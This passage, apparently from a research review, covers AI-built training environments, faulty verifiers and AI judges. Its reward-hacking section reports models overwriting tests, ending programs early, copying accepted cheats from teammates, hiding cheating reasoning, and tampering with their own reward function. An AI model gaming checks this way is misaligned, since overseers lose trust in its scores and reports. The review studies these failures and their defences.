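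How much that error rate matters depends on the kind of error. The most common cause was that resetting a website filled its database with different random contents, so the stored answer no longer matched. This kind of error would usually reject a correct attempt rather than accept a wrong one. Chae and colleagues trained their models only on successful attempts, so false rejections would waste compute but teach the models little that was incorrect.

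They trained two small models and tested them on websites not used in training. On WebArena-Lite, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights improved from 7.9 to 13.9 percent, and a Llama model with 3 billion improved from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. On a second benchmark, which uses live websites, the models gained 7 and 13 percentage points. Both still scored far below GPT-4o, which got 31.5 percent on WebArena-Lite.

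Copying software is also useful when an existing environment is accurate but slow. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash produce faster versions of five games and physics simulations. Model costs ranged from five cents for Pong to about $6 for a Pokémon battle simulator, although the $6 figure is extrapolated from part of the work.

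The Pokémon simulator ran about 22,000 times faster during training, mainly because the new version runs tens of thousands of battles at once on a graphics chip. A Game Boy emulator ran only 1.5 times faster, and a simulator of a running robot ran only 4 percent faster than Google's already optimized version.

A copy of an existing environment is easier to verify than a new environment, because its behaviour can be compared with the original's. Karten and colleagues fed the same actions to the original and the copy and compared the results, then checked that a player trained in one did equally well in the other. Tests of whole episodes weren't always enough. For the running robot, an agent that received only those tests still failed after 42 attempts, while one that could also test individual components succeeded after five.

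Faster simulation speeds up practice on existing tasks but doesn't provide new tasks. It would also help large language models less than the small networks in this study, since a language model probably spends most of its practice time generating text.

### What people still supplied

The model costs in these studies are low. Shen and colleagues estimate that each of their environments cost 1 to 3 cents, so all 3,300 cost less than $100. The model then made at least 16 attempts in each training environment, averaging about 60 turns per attempt, so practising in the environments almost certainly took more compute than building them. These figures leave out the work people did before the pipeline ran, and sometimes afterwards.

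| Study | Builder | Learner | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noronha and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 billion weights | Subjects, tools and a list of task structures; manual checks of every retained productivity task |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen models | 35 billion | Families of problems, each with software to generate and solve examples; source documents |
| Zhang and colleagues | A language model, with GPT-4 as checker | Under 10 million | Descriptions of websites; categories of fault and rules for repairing them |
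| He and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 billion | Keywords; sample problems from two benchmarks; criteria for a good puzzle |
| Chae and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 3 and 4 billion | Real websites to copy, chosen from existing benchmarks; definitions of easy and hard tasks |
| Karten and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Mostly about 2 million | Original simulators or published game rules; prompts and the structure of the tests |

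In every study, people decided what the models should practise. This affects the coverage of the data more than its quantity. Once a family of problems exists, Shen and colleagues' pipeline can produce as many new examples as a lab wants, and make them larger. To add a new family, people have to choose a suitable mathematical problem and connect software that solves it.

He and colleagues automated more of this step by having Claude turn about 100 keywords into 418 kinds of puzzle. The variety seems to have helped. With the total number of puzzles held constant, training on 25, 100 and 400 kinds gave scores of 71.2, 69.9 and 75.2 on Big-Bench Hard. The dip at 100 kinds suggests a good deal of chance variation. Big-Bench Hard was also one of the two benchmarks that supplied sample problems for the keywords, so people had partly steered the puzzles towards the test. That can't explain all of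 the improvement, because the model's score on a separate benchmark of grade-school mathematics rose from 82.3 to 91.4.

None of the six studies overcomes Reed's objection to simulated practice. An agent that practises on AutoGym's invented supplier records can learn to spot an outdated policy, but it can't learn how often real suppliers deliver late. The studies use databases, puzzles and games, where a program can determine what happened. For open-ended answers, AutoGym still relies partly on a language model's judgment.

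### Whether a model can build practice for its equal

Four of the six studies found that training models in generated environments improved their results on outside benchmarks. Noronha and colleagues trained one model but reported only that its score rose on the generated tasks. Karten and colleagues tested whether their fast versions matched the originals, but not whether training in them improved a model on other tasks.

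The models that improved were mostly small, and the models that built their environments were usually much stronger. The smaller models learned from their own attempts rather than by copying the builder's solutions, so this isn't distillation in the usual sense. But a strong builder may write better tasks and more reliable verifiers than the learner could. An intelligence explosion would need the best available model to build environments for its own successor.

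Shen and colleagues came closest to testing this. They used two copies of the same 35-billion-parameter model, one to build environments and the other to learn in them. All the environments were versions of the knapsack problem, in which an agent chooses items under a limited budget. Training raised the learner's score from 0.43 to 0.84 in the smallest version (6 items and 5 periods) and from 0.09 to 0.95 in the largest (11 items and 11 periods).

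A model can challenge an equally capable one in this way because, as the builder, it sees all the hidden numbers and the best result, while the learner has to discover the numbers by acting. The builder's weakness mainly led to wasted effort. In a separate test on three other kinds of problem, the 35-billion-weight model produced 21 usable environments from 30 requests, while the stronger Qwen3.7-Max produced 30.

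However, the researchers tested the knapsack learners only on new knapsack environments of the same size. The environments behind the gains on outside benchmarks appear to have come from Qwen3.7-Max. Ordinary software also solved every problem, so the builder never had to devise one whose solution nobody could compute. SPADE, the self-play system in which one model designs environments and learns in them, provides better evidence about performance on outside benchmarks, although the model relied on documents written mostly by people to design the environments.

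AutoGym suggests that a model may be able to write tasks that challenge a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tasks, and 39 percent of the harder set was difficult for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, even after people had checked that the tasks were solvable. But Noronha and colleagues did not train Opus on the tasks, so it is unknown whether doing so would have improved it.

None of the six studies had an improved learner build the next set of environments. In the knapsack experiment, each learner started again from the original model and the builder never changed. The larger problems produced larger gains, which is encouraging, but people had made the problem size adjustable before the experiment began.

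## How models exploit faulty verifiers

A model that builds environments for its successor also builds the verifiers, some of which will accept work they should reject. On a test, such mistakes only add a little to the score, but they do more damage in training because a trick that passes becomes more common in the next batch of attempts. Getting a high score from the verifier without doing what the task's author intended is called reward hacking.

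### Why hard tasks suffer most

Suppose a verifier rewards every correct solution and 1 percent of wrong ones. If a model solves a task in 2 percent of its attempts, about a third of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If it solves the task in only 0.2 percent, the verifier rewards 20 correct solutions and about 100 wrong ones in every 10,000 attempts, so about five in six rewarded attempts are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls this proportion the hacked share.

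| Attempts that truly succeed | Hacked share when the verifier accepts 1% of wrong solutions | Wrong solutions it could accept if the hacked share is to stay at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1 in 9 |
| 20% | 4% | 1 in 36 |
| 2% | 33% | 1 in 440 |
| 0.2% | 83% | 1 in 4,500 |

A verifier that works well on easy tasks can be nearly useless on hard ones, where a strong model has the most to learn.

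How much harm a given hacked share does in reinforcement learning depends on the kind of mistake. Random mistakes partly cancel out. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that random errors multiply the average training signal by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

Here J is 0.99, so training still moves in the right direction on average, though with much more noise on hard tasks. In one experiment, researchers reversed the scores on 40 percent of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent when all the scores were right, but a Llama model collapsed with only 30 percent of the scores reversed.

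Mistakes with a pattern are worse, because the model can learn the pattern. In another experiment in the survey, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a reliable verifier. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

To see why a pattern matters, suppose that all the wrong solutions accepted in the 0.2 percent case use the same trick. Suppose also, as a simplification, that training multiplies the probability of every rewarded kind of attempt by the same factor. The trick then stays five times as common as correct solutions, so once every attempt passes, the model solves the task only one time in six. The ratio could get worse, because one trick may work on thousands of tasks that each need a different solution.

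*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this kind of search during training. When a weak model judged medical answers, the answers failed to meet 39 percent of the criteria for which they newly gained credit early in training, and 65 percent later on.

### Common faults and how often models exploit them

Weak tests check only part of what the task requires. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule but checks only whether each example gets the right label. Trained models listed the labels instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks. In other environments, the answer has leaked, for instance because the original fix is still in the project's history or on the internet. In a third group of environments, the model can change the files or programs that calculate its score. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026)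 cites cases in which models overwrote tests or ended a program early to get a passing result.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. They told three frontier models to look for ways to pass without doing the work, and the models found at least one in 409 tasks, or 22 percent. Of these, 238 came from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. But 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, were also vulnerable, so the problem isn't confined to AI-written environments.

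Those models were following instructions to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects measurements of models that had no such instructions. The coding company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one difficult programming benchmark. METR (2026) also found cheating in at least 16 percent of the runs that looked successful across its hardest evaluation tasks.

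Telling a model not to cheat may have little effect. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts with the original prompt, 80 percent when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 70 percent when the prompt asked it not to reward hack.

It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. In two studies Rogero cites, they generally did, except for one company's models in each, and in a third they cheated less. But the tricks have become more elaborate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR and the research group Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents in a July incident had put much of their effort into learning how they were scored.

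These figures come from tests, and labs rarely publish equivalent figures for training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is an exception. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

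### Accepted code that maintainers would reject

A verifier can also accept poor work from a model that isn't trying to cheat. In a March study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. METR told them that the changes had passed automatic tests, but not whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

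Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since they had only one attempt and no reviewer feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. But a lab that used only these tests in training would give full marks to many changes that a maintainer would reject, and the scores wouldn't train the model to fix their flaws.

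The tests in SWE-bench Verified also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), from February, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems:

- in 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name that the task never mentions
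- in 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out
- in 5.1 percent, there were other faults

OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the proportion of faulty problems in the full set of 500 is probably lower. Still, the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16 percent of the full set.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had been trained on some of the answers. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used information it had learned in training about the project's later release notes.

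OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken too.

A test that rejects correct solutions can encourage cheating during training. If an honest solution scores 0, the only attempts that earn a reward are those that recall the answer, find it or get round the test. Zhang and colleagues found that many tasks in generated environments are impossible. These tasks create the same incentive if the scoring has a loophole. Anthropic reports that environments a model can exploit, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

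### How cheating spreads between agents

Labs increasingly have many agents work together, and when one agent finds a trick, the others can copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

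Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents responded to what the system accepted as well as to the example of other agents cheating. Telling agents who worked alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. An AI reviewer gave only partial protection. It rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, perhaps because the record still showed them a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents helped more, especially before the system had accepted a cheat.

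Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The models' weights didn't change, so the habit of cheating could only pass through text. Among agents that moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. The habit might last longer if a lab trained its next model on the team's accepted work, but Vaid did not test that.

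### Whether errors compound from one model to the next

Suppose a model learns to cheat because some of its verifiers were faulty, and the lab then has it write verifiers for its successor. It may overlook the faults it learned to exploit, or write tests that are easy to pass. The successor would learn more ways to cheat and write even worse verifiers. The models' scores would keep rising, so the lab might not notice the problem.

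Errors passed from one set of verifiers to the next don't necessarily grow. In a made-up example, suppose each new set inherits 80 percent of the previous set's false-acceptance rate and adds 0.2 percentage points of its own. A rate of 1 percent then stays at 1 percent. If each set inherits 120 percent, the rate reaches about 4 percent after five generations and 11 percent after ten. Outside checks can prevent runaway growth without catching every error, but they must keep the inherited share below 100 percent.

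Nobody seems to have measured that share. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers for long agent tasks, but no studies of training with those verifiers. They describe an experiment that tested whether models inherit cheating through training data. Researchers trained six models on another model's work, only 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not been trained on that work also learned to cheat, but their real performance only stopped improving. The small amount of cheating in the training data seems to have made the outcome worse without making cheating much more common, though the samples are tiny.

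Rogero describes a harmless case in which an OpenAI reward model, built to encourage a "nerdy" personality, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI trained later models on some of these outputs, so the later models mentioned goblins excessively too. The case shows that a scoring error can pass between models in practice. This error was easy to spot, but an error such as accepting slightly incomplete accounting work would be much harder to notice.

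To test how far learned cheating can spread within a model, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 of its real environments that were vulnerable to reward hacking. In simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to attack other systems to complete a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. A lab would have little reason to trust verifiers that such a model wrote, although writing a lenient verifier for another model differs from tampering with one's own score.

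### Hidden checks and adversarial testing

A lab can keep some checks out of training and compare their results with the training scores. If the training scores rise but the results on the held-out checks don't, the model is probably exploiting a flaw in the verifier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known flaws so that a program can count how often a model exploits them.

Trusted checks can also correct the training itself, but how much checking is needed varies widely. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes one study in which correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented a collapse, provided that the researchers chose which problems to label instead of picking them at random. In another study, where the model could exploit a pattern in the verifier's errors, preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier at every second step, and a lab that had one would hardly need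 the faulty verifier. Even then, the model kept exploiting the pattern.

Another approach is to attack the verifiers before training starts. Zeng and colleagues had one copy of a model look for ways to cheat while another repaired the verifier. The attacker could read the verifier's code. After each repair, the system checked that known correct solutions still passed and that a fresh model could still solve the task without cheating. Then the attacker tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

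The models doing this work were weaker than the ones the researchers used to test the result. The table shows how often the stronger Claude Opus 5 succeeded when told to cheat, before and after the repairs. KernelBench tasks involve writing faster programs for graphics chips.

| Tasks | Cheating without seeing the verifier | Cheating with its code visible | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 70% → 12% | 99% → 63% | 93% → 91% |
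| KernelBench | 93% → 0% | 98% → 81% | 99% → 98% |
| SETA (generated) | 90% → 35% | 99% → 74% | 95% → 90% |

This is good evidence that a lab can use current models to make verifiers safer for future ones, at least across the present gap in ability. The improvement was smallest on the automatically generated tasks when the attacker couldn't see the code. Later rounds also helped less. On Terminal Bench, with the code visible and the verifier already isolated in a preliminary step, the first two rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from 96 to 77 percent, while the last five reduced it only from 67 to 63 percent.

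Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on the repaired environments. A model in training usually can't read the verifier's code, but it makes a huge number of attempts and gets a score for each, so it may find faults that Claude Opus 5 missed in three tries.

### Formal proof and better-behaved models

Formal proof is the strongest check where it applies. A program such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can't pass with a persuasive but wrong argument. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of experiments in which models trained on their own majority answers, with a Lean proof as an extra check, did about as well as models trained on the true answers. One model scored 35.4 with the first method and 35.6 with the second.

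Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. A model that translates problems into formal statements for its successor could make such mistakes, and Lean would still accept any valid proofs of the faulty statements. Lean can't check most office work at all, because that work has no formal statement.

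It would also help if models cheated less. Claude Opus 5.5's results in Vaid's experiments show that a capable model can resist strong encouragement to cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Barber and Denain heard that models had improved over the previous year, though reward hacking was still the builders' main concern.

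Developers can limit the harm with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable. Cheating then doesn't teach the model to break instructions, and it spreads less to other behaviour. Rogero calls this relatively successful but notes that it has gaps and that nobody has a good understanding of why it works. Penalising a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating is riskier, because the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

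However, even an entirely honest model can write code that is wrong or badly written and receive full marks for it if the test is weak. The maintainers in METR's study rejected code for these faults.

### Whether checking keeps up

Better models are better at checking, and they cost much less than human experts. OpenAI says that flaws in benchmarks are easier to find than they were a short time ago, because AI agents can examine tests and attempted solutions in much greater depth. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, a pipeline of agents with a human making the final judgment identified 200 broken tasks, while teams of engineers identified 249. But the pipeline found fewer than half as many tasks whose main problem was weak tests, which let bad solutions pass (4.1 percent of the benchmark, against 9.4 percent).

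Each tenfold drop in a model's success rate also requires a roughly tenfold drop in the verifier's false acceptances to keep the share of accepted answers that are hacks constant. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which a model checked answers without a reference solution. As the model producing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the unchanged checker caught fell from 68 to 17 percent. A lab that improved both models might do better, but it would have to improve the checker just to keep catching the same share of wrong answers.

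Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. The company seems to have fallen behind in the spring, when automated monitors flagged environments faster than people could review them and reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags. It recovered by rebuilding its process, but this meant making no changes to its environments for a month. In February, it had also discarded three days of training after a model started gaming its rewards.

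On this evidence, checking improves as models become more capable, but doesn't reliably keep pace with their ability. Checking comes closest to keeping up where a program can run the work in isolation and compare it with a known result, as in much of coding and some AI research. There, a lab seems able to deal with faulty verifiers by using more compute and time. On harder tasks without a known result, each unit of compute could produce less useful data as models improve, unless the lab finds checks that don't depend on the models it is training.

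## Experiments on replacing human judgment with AI feedback

No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful or whether a research plan deserves six months of work. For tasks like these, labs have relied on people to state the values a model should follow, recognise good answers, and choose research directions. AI models have taken over some of these jobs much more fully than others.

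### From human raters to AI raters

In learning from human preferences, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A reward model scores answers to predict which ones people will prefer. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. After training on tens of thousands of human comparisons, it can score millions of new answers during reinforcement learning. But its scores are based only on the raters' choices, so a new kind of task usually needs new ratings.

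In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used AI instead of human raters to judge whether answers were harmful. They wrote 16 short principles. In the first stage, a model answered a request meant to provoke a harmful response, criticised its answer against one principle, and rewrote it. They then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each request, and an AI rater picked the one that fitted a principle better. This produced about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied another 135,000 for helpfulness.

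Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as helpful. With too much training, though, it told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", or offered similar stock reassurance, in most of its answers to provocative requests.

In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI feedback more directly by training copies of a small model on each and asking people to judge the results. People preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to the original model's 71 percent of the time, and the human-trained model's 73 percent of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. The AI-trained model gave harmless answers 88 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the human-trained one. The AI rater was usually much larger than the model in training,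 but when it was the same size, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's 68 percent of the time.

In 2023, then, AI could already replace most human raters for everyday answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, another study from that year by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 percent of clear-cut comparisons between chatbot answers, while the experts agreed with one another on 81 percent.

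*Constitutional AI* left the choice of values to people, who wrote the principles. Anthropic's staff also wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in 2026, though Claude models commented on drafts. Relying on people to write the principles is unlikely to slow AI progress, because a few pages can guide any number of AI ratings. In the growth model with human data H, this work would be a small fixed addition. The difficulty is in applying the values to cases that the principles don't settle.

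### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of smaller ones. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain. A doctor's rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and 2 for using plain language. An answer that does only the first and last earns 7 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.7. A judge can check whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance even if it couldn't tell which of two answers gave better medical advice.

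Experts can write the criteria, but this is expensive. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Models can also write rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had language models write a separate rubric for each medical or scientific question, then trained a model with 7 billion weights on the resulting scores. On part of HealthBench, that model scored roughly 30 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall marks. Rubrics worked less well when the model writing them had no reference answer.

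That dependence on reference answers limits what model-written rubrics can do. A rubric makes an expert's knowledge reusable, but someone has to know what a good answer contains. A rubric also rewards only what its writer thought of, and models in training can exploit what it leaves out, as they do with weak tests. Human experts face the same problem once a model's answers are better than theirs, because they may omit criteria that only a better answer would have suggested.

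### Models that judge themselves

A lab could do without separate raters by having a model judge its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), starting from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights and a few thousand human-written examples. The model answered each request several times and scored its answers, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, rose from 10 to 20 percent. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 79 to 82 percent. But its answers more than doubled in length, so part of the gain in win rate may reflect the judge's bias toward long answers.

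Training a judge on its own verdicts can reinforce its mistakes. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, looked for a way to train the judge without using its own scores as labels. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger's reward is, in most cases,

reward = 1 − average score of the Solver's answers − penalty for repetition

so it looks for tasks that the Solver does badly. The Solver then practises on the tasks where its scores vary most, because those give it the most to learn from. Finally, the Judge trains on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it:

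- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has practised answering.
- An answer that the models built by splitting the task into parts should beat the Solver's answer in one go.

The second kind of pair is a small version of the amplification that Davidson hopes will take data beyond human quality. Chu and colleagues tested it by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. In the first round, the divided answer won only 21 percent of the time, so most of these labels were wrong. The Solver first had to become good enough at the parts, and the divided answer won more than half the time from the fourth round and about 70 to 80 percent later. Meanwhile, the Solver's win rate against the Challenger fell from 88 percent to about 66 percent as the tasks got harder for both, so the two sources of labels were useful at different times.

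The table shows the results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The checkable tests mostly cover mathematics and reasoning, and the open-ended ones cover writing and general requests.

| Training | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero (majority vote) | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, Judge fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, Judge also learns | 54.4 | 20.8 |

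The version with a fixed Judge kept pace with the full version for three rounds and then levelled off. The full version was still improving in the tenth round, whereas R-Zero had peaked in the second. Ten rounds is long for self-play with language models, and it is encouraging that the Judge's improvement sustained the gains. Still, the version with a fixed Judge achieved about 80 percent of the total gain on checkable tests and 60 percent on open-ended ones.

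The label "zero data" also applies to only part of the system, because the Judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preferences that people helped to curate. AI judges score all three open-ended benchmarks. About two thirds of the open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6 to 29, while the creative writing score on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, rose from 0.9 to 2.2. Chu and colleagues did not test whether people liked the answers better or whether the method works with larger models.

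### What AI judges favour

Length is the best-measured bias. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), asked one GPT-4 model to answer concisely or at length. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 23 percent when it was concise and 64 percent when it was wordy. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 42–52 percent. A lab can make similar corrections in training, but only for biases it knows about.

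Judges also tend to favour text like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. In a related study, Chen and colleagues report that when nine models revised their translations of long literary texts, the gains were mainly in fluency, style and terminology. Accuracy improved less, and less consistently. The revisions moved the text towards the revising model's usual style instead of fixing the draft's errors.

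If the judge and the next model come from the same family, these tastes could become stronger with each generation, as faults in verifiers can. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is consistent with such an effect, though OpenAI's training methods may not be the cause.

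### Expert judgment between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two plausible AI safety research plans is better. Far fewer people can make this judgment than can tell a clear summary from a muddled one, and those who can often disagree.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and 10 safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience evaluated them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored one at least two points above the other. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

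The researchers often disagreed with each other, which shows how hard the task is. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched 68 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 77 percent on the final 92 pairs. The figure is 83 percent on just the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

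The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time. It scored 48 percent with little reasoning, so thinking longer seems to help it, but most models didn't improve with more reasoning. Almost all the other models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best at other work, so general progress evidently hadn't carried over to this test.

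With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The gap between 60 and 77 percent is more reliable, though readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong questioned the comparison because the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the project's researchers replied, accepting that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion.

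Some of the models' errors look correctable. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The instructions told models not to concentrate on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models still concentrated on it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

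Other errors may be impossible to correct because there may be no right answer. Baig and colleagues sorted the researchers' disagreements by cause. They found that 17 percent came from one person misreading the proposal and 9 percent from not knowing earlier work, but 23 percent came from different expectations about how AI systems behave and 21 percent from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Only experiments can settle the disagreements about how AI systems behave, and a few pages of principles wouldn't have resolved the differences in values that led researchers to weigh the criteria differently.

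### Why more judges may not help

If AI judges are each right 60 percent of the time and make independent errors, the majority verdict of eleven would be right about 75 percent of the time, close to the human figure on TASTE. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority verdict is no more accurate than a single judge's.

Real judges probably fall in between. Suppose each judge has a 75 percent chance of being right on 70 percent of questions, but a shared bias lowers that chance to 25 percent on the other 30 percent. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall.

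| Number of judges | Independent errors | A shared bias on some questions | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% | 60% |

With a shared bias, accuracy never exceeds 70 percent. Adding judges makes the verdict more reliable on questions that each judge usually gets right, but it also makes the verdict wrong more often on questions where the bias usually misleads them. A lab that tracked only how often its judges agreed would not notice the problem. Fable 5's errors on proposals that answered the same question seem to be of the second kind.

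Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

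Discussion between human researchers worked in TASTE partly because they made different mistakes. If one researcher misread a proposal, the other usually hadn't. Copies of a model can also catch each other's slips, but they are much less likely to notice errors they all tend to make.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

AI judgment already looks much better on questions that a training run can settle. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark *TasteVal* (2026) gives a model a fixed problem in AI research, such as choosing data for pretraining. The model decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming so coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks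 as the standard.

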